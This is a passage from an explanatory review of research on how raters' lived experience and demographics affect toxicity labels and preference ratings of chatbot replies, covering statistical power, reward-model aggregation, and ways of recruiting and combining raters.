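Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of US raters score the same 25,500 comments from a news commenting platform. Raters in the first pool identified as African American, and those in the second as LGBTQ. The third was a control pool of people who were neither, so it differed slightly from the random mix a developer would normally hire. A third of the comments mentioned African American people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

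Five people from each pool rated each comment, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. They judged how toxic the comment was, meaning how likely it was to make someone leave a discussion, and whether it contained insults, threats, profanity or attacks on someone's identity. In the odds ratios below, a number above 1 means the specialized pool was more likely than the control pool to apply the label.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
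|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

The LGBTQ pool's toxicity scores differed significantly from the control pool's, but the difference was tiny. The odds ratio was 1.04, so if the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call about 20.6% toxic. The study could detect such a small difference only because it had so many ratings. The African American pool's scores did not differ significantly from the control pool's (p = 0.132).

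The pools differed more on individual comments, in both directions. For about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-step scale. Four of the five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. All the LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, rated as toxic a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behavior. These are among the most extreme cases, and with five raters per pool, chance alone would produce some large gaps. Comparing two sets of five control raters would show how many to expect from chance.

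Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no gap. They recommend having specialized pools rate such comments to check whether opinions differ. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because 71% is only slightly more than the two thirds of all comments that the researchers had chosen for mentioning one of the groups.

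The recruitment process may also have made the pools more alike. Candidates answered 50 practice questions, with an explanation after each mistake, and had to get at least 75% right. The company that hired them then kept the most accurate candidates. The questions left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but all the candidates still learned the same general idea of toxicity from them.

The researchers then trained a toxicity detector on each pool's labels. The detector trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best on a standard set of hate speech tests but worst on a sample of ordinary news comments. The detector trained on the African American pool's labels did best on the news comments. The standard labels for those comments came from a general pool of raters, so a detector scores high on them partly by matching the majority's ratings.

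### Belonging to a group and having the experience

Goyal and colleagues used group membership as a stand-in for lived experience, but a straight rater may have received more abuse online than a gay rater. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked raters about both their identity and their experience of online abuse. They had 17,280 US adults each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan, then estimated how each trait related to calling a comment toxic, with the other traits held constant.

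LGBTQ raters had 1.64 times the odds of other raters. People who said they had been the target of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of people who had not, so the experience mattered separately from group membership. But people who had seen others targeted had lower odds (0.78), which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be due to desensitization. A developer who recruited for "experience of online abuse" without separating targets from witnesses might therefore see no effect. The raters answered questions about these experiences after reading the comments, which may have influenced what they remembered.

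The importance of religion to the rater had the largest effect, though a developer would be unlikely to recruit for it. People who said religion was very important to them had 1.84 times the odds of those who said it was not important. If widowed raters are older and more religious than other raters, a difference in their labels might have little to do with bereavement.

Group membership doesn't reliably predict the direction of rating differences either. According to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), people are only slightly inclined to rate hatred of their own group as worse than outsiders do, and this isn't true of every group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that comparing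 insiders with outsiders hides disagreement among insiders.

### How little demographics reveal about a rater

Recruitment platforms already record demographics, so a developer may want to use them instead of asking raters about their experience. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well demographics predict an individual rater's labels. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 US raters had judged texts such as tweets, emails and chatbot conversations. The judgments covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and, for the chatbot conversations, safety.

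Researchers trained a language model to predict the label a particular rater would give. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number for the rater, which let it learn that person's habits from their other labels. On new texts from familiar raters, demographics improved predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number didn't improve them further.

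The researchers then tested the model on raters it had never seen. As expected, the number didn't help, but demographics barely helped either. If the model had learned how older women with degrees judge politeness, for example, it should have been able to apply this to a new rater from that group.

Its earlier improvement had come mostly from raters with a unique combination of traits. The offensiveness data included only one nonbinary white rater aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so that description identified a single person. For common profiles, such as white women in their fifties with a college degree, demographics brought no consistent improvement.

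Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adjusted an automatic filter that hides comments. With one setting for everyone, the filter was right 37% of the time. Separate settings for each age group raised this to 44%, but separate settings for LGBTQ and other users brought no improvement. A setting for each person raised it to 68%, though that figure is probably too high because the researchers seem to have tested each person's setting on the same 20 comments they used to choose it.

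How much the rater matters also depends on how much the texts differ. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexist tweets, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and random error accounted for the other 8%. Two competent replies to a widower are much more alike than a sexist tweet and a harmless one, so the rater could matter more when judging those replies.

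These results are a reason not to use demographics as a substitute for experience. But like Li and colleagues' study of matched raters, they don't test experience itself, so they don't show that it would predict labels better than demographics do.

One study that did include experiences found that they barely improved predictions of people's judgments. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, predicted commenters' verdicts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They also gave their model up to five of each commenter's other posts. The model's F1 score (out of 100) was 56.0 without these posts, 56.1 with posts about experiences and 58.6 with posts that revealed demographics.

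But "experiences" here meant hobbies, possessions and jobs, such as owning five cats or working as an engineer, which have no particular connection to most disputes. The model did best, at 62.6, when it read the five posts most similar to the dispute, whatever they revealed about the commenter. This fits the idea that an experience is useful only if it matches the text, though similar posts may also have helped by revealing a commenter's opinions.

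### Bringing experience to mind before rating

Raters with relevant experience may also fail to think of it, so Munir and colleagues designed the conversation in their experiment to bring it to mind. They used recruitment filters to select 52 people with direct experience of a topic and 52 without it. In each group, 30 people had the conversation first and 22 went straight to the rating. Everyone then scored ten posts on one topic, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), for a total of 1,040 labels.

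The researchers created 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality that contained no slurs or threats, and kept only those that someone with direct experience might read differently from other people. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable," which one reader might take as nostalgia and another as a coded complaint about immigrants.

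The conversation began with a short story on the same topic as the posts. For immigration, the story described two crowds outside a meeting about housing for undocumented migrants, one demanding stricter borders and the other handing out hot tea. A chatbot then asked about the rater's own life. It had to ask one question at a time and could not praise or summarize the answers. Each question had to build on something specific the rater had said. If an answer was 12 words or fewer, the chatbot stayed on the subject and asked for a concrete memory.

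It was instructed to explore seven areas without naming them: upbringing and culture, language, class and work, race, gender and sexuality, disability, and closeness to the people most affected. After at most five answers, a language model turned the conversation into a first-person story of at least 120 words. The model was instructed to keep the rater's own words and add nothing. The rater reviewed the story and could reopen it while scoring the posts. Raters in the comparison group did none of this, and their introduction to the study didn't mention lived experience.

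The averages for the four groups were:

| Raters | Harm, no conversation | Harm, after conversation | Relevance to own life, no conversation | Relevance to own life, after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited for experience | 2.88 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| Recruited for lacking it | 2.68 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.19 |

Recruiting for experience made no detectable difference to the harm scores (p = 0.61), even though the researchers had picked posts that ought to divide the two groups. However, groups of 52 are too small to rule out a modest difference.

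Raters who had the conversation gave an average harm score of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for those who did not (p = 0.029), and they gave higher scores to 25 of the 30 posts. They called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the other raters. The average score rose more among people recruited for lacking the experience (0.40 points against 0.28), but Munir and colleagues tested each increase separately, not the difference between them.

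The fall in agreement after the conversation came from the posts about religion and gender. On immigration, which had more than half of the raters, Krippendorff's alpha rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. The average harm score for posts only about gender hardly changed (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), but the scores became more spread out, apparently because some raters became stricter and others more lenient.

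### Experience as a state

Munir and colleagues conclude that lived experience works more like a state that an interface can activate than like a fixed trait. On this view, a widowed rater halfway through a long list of replies may judge them much as anyone else would, until something reminds her of her own experience.

Raters' explanations for their scores give this some support. The researchers compared 120 explanations from 12 raters with the stories made from their conversations. In 73% of the explanations that shared a theme with the rater's story, the rater based the judgment on their own position or knowledge. In explanations with no visible link to the story, 30% did, which was not reliably different from the 21% among raters who had no conversation. Ten of the 12 raters wrote both linked and unlinked explanations, so the same person could draw on their experience for one post and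 not for the next.

A smaller study provides similar evidence. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of two advertisements and to say which parts of their identity had shaped their view. One Black woman drew on her gender when reading a job advertisement and on her ethnicity when reading one for a beauty product. Another participant called the job advertisement "very fair", then reconsidered when she noticed that requiring native English speakers would exclude fluent bilinguals. But the study had no comparison group, so some workers might have had the same thoughts without being asked about their identity.

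Raters' guesses about what the researchers wanted could also explain Munir and colleagues' results. Having just discussed their own lives, raters may have thought they were supposed to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that people trying to please would have agreed more, whereas agreement fell. But raters may instead have thought they were supposed to use their own backgrounds, which would also have lowered agreement. Two of the 12 raters ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, which looks more like meeting an expectation than remembering something relevant.

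The opening stories may themselves have affected the ratings. The one for religion described hostile reviews and a boycott against a bakery that had celebrated a religious minority's holiday. Average harm scores rose most for posts purely about religion, from 2.53 to 3.33. Reading about such hostility might make anyone warier of these posts, whatever their own history. A comparison group that read the same story and then talked about something unrelated would help to separate the effect of the story from that of the conversation.

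The language model may also have influenced raters through the stories it wrote about their lives. The researchers checked 12 of the stories against the conversations and found that five contained at least one detail that the rater's answers did not support. In half of the conversations, the rater gave mostly short, general answers, which left the model with little information for the story.

The filters are another weakness, mainly for the finding that recruitment made no difference. For gender and sexuality, any woman could count as experienced, even for a post about whether there are only two genders. For immigration, a child of refugees who was born in Canada and still lived there would have counted as lacking experience. Filters that matched people more closely to the posts might have revealed a difference.

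Even if the conversation activates raters' experience, this might not change which AI reply they prefer, because it could lower their opinion of both replies equally. It could also make them slightly less accurate about the user's feelings. In one of Israelashvili and colleagues' studies, participants who imagined themselves in someone's situation were slightly less accurate about that person's feelings.

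## How large a difference must be to show up in the data and in the trained model

Whether a study detects a difference between raters with and without lived experience depends heavily on how many people it recruits. Munir and colleagues found no difference in harm scores between 52 raters recruited for experience and 52 recruited for lacking it, while Goyal and colleagues had so many ratings that they could detect a gap too small to matter. Whether a difference changes the trained chatbot depends on how many of the labels come from experienced raters and whether they rank the replies differently from other raters. A study can therefore miss a difference that would change the chatbot, or find a large one that has no effect after training.

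### The parts of a rating

A simple statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + group effect + rater effect + reply effect + noise

Suppose replies to bereaved users average 3.5 out of 5, and widowed raters score them 0.3 points lower. One widow usually gives 0.6 points more than other widowed raters do. The reply she is rating is 0.4 points better than average, but her bad mood lowers her score by 0.2. Her score is 3.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 4.0.

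If she rates 50 replies, her generosity raises all 50 scores, and averaging them doesn't remove it. We therefore learn much less about widowed people from her 50 scores than from one score from each of 50 widows. Treating her scores as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. When Munir and colleagues tested whether their conversation raised harm scores, the p-value was 0.029 with one average per rater, but 0.00004 with all 1,040 labels counted separately.

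The replies in a study are a sample, just as the raters are. If both groups rate the same replies, a reply that raises or lowers everyone's ratings equally doesn't change the difference between the groups. But a study with only four replies might show little beyond how the groups judge those four, however many people take part.

### Raters needed to compare two groups

By convention, researchers plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of raters needed in each group is then roughly:

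n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of raters' scores within a group. In Ruttan and colleagues' study, the gap in compassion between formerly unemployed people and people who had never been unemployed was about d = 0.3. For a difference of that size, n is about 175 raters per group.

With 52 raters per group, a study reliably detects only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more. It would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three. A null result from a study of this size is good evidence against a large effect of experience, but not against a moderate one.

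Asking each rater for more scores helps only up to a point. Suppose raters' habits vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.8. To detect a gap of 0.3 points, a study would need about 175 raters per group if each scored one reply and about 74 if each scored ten. It would still need 63 if each scored an unlimited number, because only adding raters averages out the differences between them.

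### More replies or more raters

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to spread it. With the same invented figures and 1,000 scores per group, the smallest difference a study would reliably find is:

| Raters per group | Replies scored by each | Smallest difference reliably found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.54 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.26 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 points |

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that a study's chance of detecting a difference between text-summarizing systems depended on how many people shared the judging. The researchers varied that number from three to 75 while keeping 100 documents and three judgments per summary, so the total number of judgments stayed the same.

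*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied how many people should rate each item by simulating tests of two AI models against human ratings. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's were slightly worse. The study looked for the combination of items and raters that could tell the two models apart with the fewest labels. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 labels, and the combination with the fewest labels almost always had more than ten raters per item.

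In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that adding items helps most for matching the majority vote, while adding raters per item helps most for capturing the range of opinion. They conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that even with 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 raters per item.

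These simulations treated a person's ratings of different items as unrelated. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling whole raters, which preserves each person's rating habits. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. After the correction, the best number of raters per conversation on one measure rose from 40 to 100. For the social media comments that Kumar and colleagues collected, the number of labels needed on another measure rose from 500 to 2,500. Researchers can make this correction only if the dataset records which ratings came from the same person.

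*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. This doesn't conflict with the case for ten or more raters per item, because going from one rater to two adds little information about the range of opinion.

These studies all compared AI systems rather than groups of raters, but the same reasoning applies to raters. To learn whether widowed raters differ from outside raters on average, researchers need many people and a reasonable variety of replies. To learn how widowed raters divide over one pair of replies, they need many widowed raters to judge that pair. If 70% of all widowed people prefer reply A, a sample of 80 will usually give a figure within ten percentage points of that, while a sample of five will be off by at least 30 points about a third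 of the time.

### Agreement within and between groups

Two groups can have the same average score and still judge individual replies differently. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) describes a measure of this called the Group Association Index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the groups

If widowed raters agree with one another at 0.40 and with outside raters at 0.25, the index is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. A value above 1 means the group's members agree more with one another than with the other group. The index becomes unstable when both numbers are close to zero. With agreement as low as in Munir and colleagues' experiment, a small chance change in the lower number could double the index.

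*GRASP* (2023) describes a permutation test that researchers can use to check whether an index of 1.6 could be due to chance. They shuffle the labels "widowed" and "outside" among the raters, keep each person's ratings together, and recalculate the index. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of 1.6 or more, the p-value is about 0.02. Ordinary tests would be misleading because they assume the ratings are independent.

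The index can be high even when the groups prefer the same replies. If widowed raters rank the replies the same way as outside raters but give every reply a lower score, the two groups' scores agree less and the index rises. Calculating the index from choices between replies, rather than from scores, avoids this problem.

### What a mixed pool teaches the reward model

Suppose raters with lived experience prefer reply A, the question about the evenings, 70% of the time, and other raters prefer it 40% of the time. If each rater judged one pair, a study would need only about 40 people per group to detect a difference this large.

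Now suppose that a tenth of the labels come from experienced raters. The share of comparisons that A wins is:

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%

The reward model learns only this combined figure, so it gives reply B the higher score. Reply A scores higher only if experienced raters provide more than a third of the labels on messages about bereavement. The threshold applies to those labels rather than to all the labels a company collects, because the reward model's score depends on the user's message.

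The Bradley-Terry formula converts p, the share of comparisons that A wins, into a difference in reward, ln(p / (1 − p)). The last two columns below show how often the chatbot would give A after the idealised training step described earlier, if these were the only two replies and it had started out equally likely to give either. λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour.

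| Share of labels from experienced raters | Comparisons A wins | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chatbot gives A (λ = 1) | Chatbot gives A (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| A tenth | 43% | −0.28 | 43% | 6% |
| A third | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| All | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | Over 99% |

With a weak penalty, a slight majority for one response in the labels makes the chatbot almost certain to give that response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training can magnify small errors in the reward model in this way. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would push the result further toward B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the term "minority erasure" for cases where averaging loses rare but important preferences.

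A much smaller difference between groups can change the outcome if raters are nearly evenly split. If other raters preferred response A 48% of the time and experienced raters 58%, A would win once experienced raters provided more than a fifth of the labels. But a study would need nearly 400 people per group to detect that difference reliably. A developer could run a smaller study, find no difference and wrongly conclude that the choice of raters didn't matter.

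The threshold also changes when there are more than two replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when the data don't record differences between raters, standard reward training ranks replies by their Borda count, the share of comparisons a reply would win against a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose a third reply, C, asks about the evenings and also mentions one local group. Experienced raters, now 40% of the pool, rank the replies C, A, B, and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. B wins 60% of its comparisons. C wins 40% against B and all of them against A, for an average of 70%, so C gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer B.

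If the developer left A out of the data, B would win, so the influence of experienced raters depends partly on which replies the developer includes. Halpern and colleagues explain that this method favors broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones. That helps experienced raters if they favor a compromise like C, but not if they favor a reply that most other raters dislike.

### Lower scores and different choices

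If raters with lived experience score every reply half a point lower than other raters do, their preference labels stay the same. The group effect in the model of a rating is also the same for every reply, so it can't change which reply wins. Modeling such a change requires another term for a group effect that differs between replies. In Chen and colleagues' study, the gap between cancer patients and specialists was mostly a constant shift.

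Some training methods use scores directly instead of choices. One of them, group relative policy optimization, takes each reply's score and subtracts the average score of the replies to the same message, so a constant shift cancels there too. The shift doesn't cancel if a developer compares scores from different people, because two equally good replies could then appear half a point apart.

The shift also matters when a company uses a fixed score as a pass mark. Suppose it releases a chatbot only if the replies average at least 4 out of 5. Outside raters give an average of 4.2 and experienced raters give 3.7, so the chatbot passes only with the outside raters. If a tenth of the raters are experienced, the average is 4.15 and it still passes. The effect can be larger if the company uses the mark to decide which replies to keep as training examples. If reply scores follow a bell curve with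 a standard deviation of 0.5, about 66% of replies would reach 4 with the outside raters, but only 27% with the experienced raters.

A shift can also hide or reveal a preference at the end of the scale. If a lenient rater slightly prefers one reply but gives both a 5, the scores don't show the preference. A stricter rater with the same preference might give them a 4 and a 5.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

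In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between groups carry over into trained models. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate AI replies, and used a statistical model to separate group effects from those of individual raters and items. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher among Black participants than among white participants, and 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals.

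The researchers then trained seven small language models on each group's ratings separately. An AI judge found emotional awareness more often in replies from models trained on liberals' ratings than in replies from those trained on conservatives', by about five percentage points. The gap between models trained on white participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants' ratings was similar. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's.

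If every comparison had used a single person's ratings, a constant difference in scores between the groups would have cancelled out. So the groups may have ranked some replies differently, or the training pairs may have combined scores from different people. All seven models learned from the same raters, so their consistency suggests that the training reliably picks up whatever is in those ratings, but another sample of liberals and conservatives might have produced a different gap.

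The study grouped raters by demographics, and its messages were questions about gender, many of them hostile, rather than accounts of distress. It also trained each model on only one group's labels. A group that provided a tenth of the labels in a mixed pool would probably have had a much smaller effect.

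## Building a rater pool that includes people with experience

Raters with lived experience can influence a chatbot only if a developer recruits them and asks questions that their experience helps them answer. According to what developers have published, the raters who judge replies to people in distress are mostly clinicians. People with lived experience more often advise on how the chatbot should behave than rate its replies.

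### Who rates these replies now

OpenAI draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped with tasks such as writing ideal replies or rating the safety of existing ones, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI had earlier worked with physicians on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented another test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The company's physician advisers have reviewed more than 700,000 replies on health in general, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports.

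Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on preference data from what it calls "real people", and its own experts advise on sensitive conversations. It has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts to advise on Claude's replies. In this role, people with lived experience help shape the rules for Claude's replies but don't rate the replies themselves.

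Outside researchers also rely on clinicians. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians rated 375 exchanges between chatbots and simulated users as part of Microsoft's product development. For *CounselBench* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues recruited 100 mental health professionals through the freelance platform Upwork. Five of them rated each reply to 100 real questions from a counseling forum, which covered 20 topics, including grief.

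VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk, using one AI to play the user and another to judge the conversation. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) calls for experienced clinicians at every stage. In a later check, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues), six of the company's clinicians rated 90 conversations and agreed well with one another (alpha 0.77). The AI judge's ratings matched their consensus slightly better (0.81). People with lived experience had commented on the scoring rubric through surveys and meetings.

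These figures show that the clinicians applied the rubric consistently, but they don't show whether suicidal users would find the replies helpful. The clinicians also rated how realistic the simulated users seemed, with mixed results. People who have been suicidal may be better judges of realism, and asking them to rate it would not require changing the rubric.

Parks, Travers and colleagues, who work for the mental health chatbot maker Unmind, argue in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* that service users should both help set the criteria and rate conversations. The article does not test whether such ratings improve a chatbot.

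### Defining the experience

Building the pool starts with deciding what counts as experience. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) propose bringing lived experience into every stage of development, from defining the problem to monitoring a finished product. They warn that raters without relevant experience may mislabel content about health or culture. But their definition of lived experience also includes what health practitioners learn through years of work, which makes it too broad for sorting raters.

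A narrower definition names an event and a relationship, such as the death of a spouse or long-term partner. The developer should also record when the event happened, because the studies of unemployment and colostomies found that people still in a situation judged it differently from people who had left it. For a lasting condition such as blindness, the developer should record when it began. Developers can recruit people with recent and older experiences and compare their ratings, so they needn't decide in advance how long ago is too long.

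### Screening without forcing disclosure

False claims distort results most when the experience is rare. Suppose 3% of people on a recruitment platform have lost a partner and all of them say so, while 2% of the others lie about it to get the work. Of every 1,000 people, 30 are widowed and about 19 are lying, so 39% of the "widowed" pool has never lost a partner. If widowed raters prefer the question about the evenings 70% of the time and outside raters 40%, this pool will prefer it 58% of the time, and the measured gap will be 18 points instead of 30.

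A developer can make pretending harder by asking about a dozen life events before describing the job, so that applicants don't know which answer qualifies. A few weeks later, the developer can ask again for the month and year of the event and drop people whose answers conflict. If this catches nine in ten pretenders, their share of the pool falls to about 6%. Asking for a death certificate would catch more but would drive away many honest applicants.

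The screening question should match the event closely. In Munir and colleagues' experiment, people's own accounts differed from the platform's filters only on the topics where the filters covered a narrower experience than the researchers' question.

Some people will not want to say what they have been through. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria, did not require annotators to disclose personal experience of gender-based harm and made background questions optional. This protects people, but it limits what researchers can learn about how experience affects labels. A compromise is to offer "prefer not to say" and analyze the raters who choose it separately, since grouping them with raters who lack the experience would misclassify some of them.

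### Writing the guidelines with people who know the situation

Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, involved people who stutter in deciding how to label recordings of stuttered speech. Annotators for an existing dataset had learned from written descriptions and audio examples. Their agreement scores were 0.62 for repeated words, but only 0.25 for blocks, where the speaker cannot get a sound out, and 0.11 for drawn-out sounds. Two researchers who stutter later changed the labels on more than a quarter of the 2,621 clips they examined.

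Tang and colleagues first reviewed existing labels with two AI professionals who stutter and drafted guidelines. They then tried out and revised the draft with speech therapists and AI professionals who stutter. Finally, they showed people who stutter the labels on recordings of their own speech.

Participants who stutter used signs such as changes in breathing to tell one kind of stutter from another. The guidelines therefore recommend care when removing stretches without speech, which developers commonly do before training. But people who stutter and experienced therapists often heard the same speech differently. The evidence comes from interviews and workshops, so it doesn't show that a model trained on the new labels works better.

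Widowed people could similarly contribute to guidelines on bereavement, for example by pointing out when practical advice is welcome. The third phase also suggests that developers could check raters' interpretations of a message by showing them to the user who wrote it and asking whether they are right.

### Dividing the questions

A rater doesn't have to judge everything about a reply. In the CounselBench study, the same professionals answered six questions about each reply, on overall quality, empathy, fit to the person's situation, factual accuracy, harmful language and whether it gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. The separate questions revealed a problem that a single overall score would not have shown. Llama 3.3 had the highest overall average, 4.29 out of 5, but the professionals flagged 14% of its replies for medical advice, about twice the rate for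 the other two AI models.

Earlier findings suggest who should answer what:

| Question about the reply | Who should answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply would you rather have received? | Experienced raters | It asks about their own lives |
| Does it assume something the person did not write? | Experienced raters | They may recognize a wrong guess about grief |
| Is the information correct? | Professional raters | Patients missed errors in medical answers |
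| Could it cause harm? | Professional raters, with experienced raters able to raise concerns | Both groups may miss dangers |
| Did it help? | The user, some time later | Raters can only predict this |

The developer then has to turn several answers into one preference label. Averaging them would let a warm tone make up for a dangerous suggestion. VERA-MH avoids this within each part of its rubric by basing the rating on the most serious problem. A developer could similarly reject any reply that fails the safety check, then let raters with lived experience choose among the rest. But if clinicians disagree about safety as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, which replies those raters see will depend on which clinicians the developer chose.

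Raters also need to see enough bad replies. Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies that an AI judge had scored high for endorsing the user's beliefs, because these were less common than soothing ones. Such a sample is good for testing whether raters notice a problem, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

### Bringing the experience to mind

Munir and colleagues reminded raters of their own experience in a conversation before rating, which lengthened the median session from 44 to 51 minutes. A developer could hold this conversation once and reuse the rater's story in later sessions.

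Arzberger and colleagues instead made reflection part of the rating task. Workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had affected their lives. After rating the two advertisements, they highlighted the passages they found fair or unfair and explained each choice. The task took 32 minutes on average, so at £9 an hour each worker earned almost £5 for rating two texts. The method suits a small study of why people choose as they do, but it is too slow for producing thousands of preference labels.

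Reflection can also distract raters from the question. One woman responded to a beauty advertisement by writing about her feelings about her own skin, not whether the text was fair. A widow who has just described her husband's last week of life may judge which reply would comfort her today, instead of which would help a user with probate, as the guidelines require.

Munir and colleagues warn that someone could get the labels they want by using a tool that shifts people's judgments. A developer can limit this risk by randomly assigning half the raters to reflect before rating and publishing both groups' results.

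### Asking users about replies to their own messages

Users who rate replies to their own messages don't have to imagine someone else's situation. Many chatbots already have feedback buttons, and Anthropic uses conversations that people share through them to test whether newer models can recover when a conversation has started badly.

However, the people who press such buttons may not be typical users. Suppose half of bereaved users like a reply and half dislike it, but 10% of those who like it leave a rating and only 2% of those who dislike it do. About 83% of the ratings will then be positive. Developers can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of users to respond. But people in crisis should not have to fill in a survey, and leaving them out removes some of the most important cases.

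Developers can also ask raters who have lived through the situation to write a message they might have sent at the time, and then to rate replies to it. These raters know what they meant, and the developer can choose them in advance. But their memories may have changed since then, and reconstructing the message may be painful.

### Combining the labels

In the earlier example, raters with lived experience supplied a tenth of the labels. They preferred reply A, but it won only 43% of comparisons when all labels were averaged.

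Weighting counts each experienced rater's label more than once. In this example, A wins half of the weighted comparisons when each of their labels counts 4.5 times. When each counts nine times, the two groups have equal influence and A wins 55%. But the result then depends heavily on a few people. 100 labels weighted this way are only as informative as 36 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

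A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group. The experienced raters' model would score A above B by 0.85 points, and the other would score B above A by 0.41. This keeps the disagreement visible, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing between A and B. Averaging the two differences, for example, would favor A.

A more protective rule is to choose the reply whose lower score from the two models is highest, so that neither group gets a reply it strongly dislikes. But only differences between a model's reward scores have meaning. Adding ten points to every score in one model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which reply wins. The developer therefore has to measure both models' scores from a common reference reply, which acts as the default. The rule then picks whichever of A and B is the default, because either group can block a move away from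 it.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method that predicts individual raters instead of groups. It works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new text, using the text, the rater's past scores and the groups they belong to.
2. Specify a jury, such as six widowed and six outside raters.
3. Fill the seats by drawing at random from the raters who fit.
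4. Predict each juror's score for the text and average the scores, or take a majority vote if the labels are categories.
5. Repeat the draw many times and use the median jury's result.

The researchers trained the system on the social media comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected, and asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Compared with the dataset, the moderators' juries had 31.5 times the proportion of nonbinary people and 2.9 times the proportion of people who weren't white, and they changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

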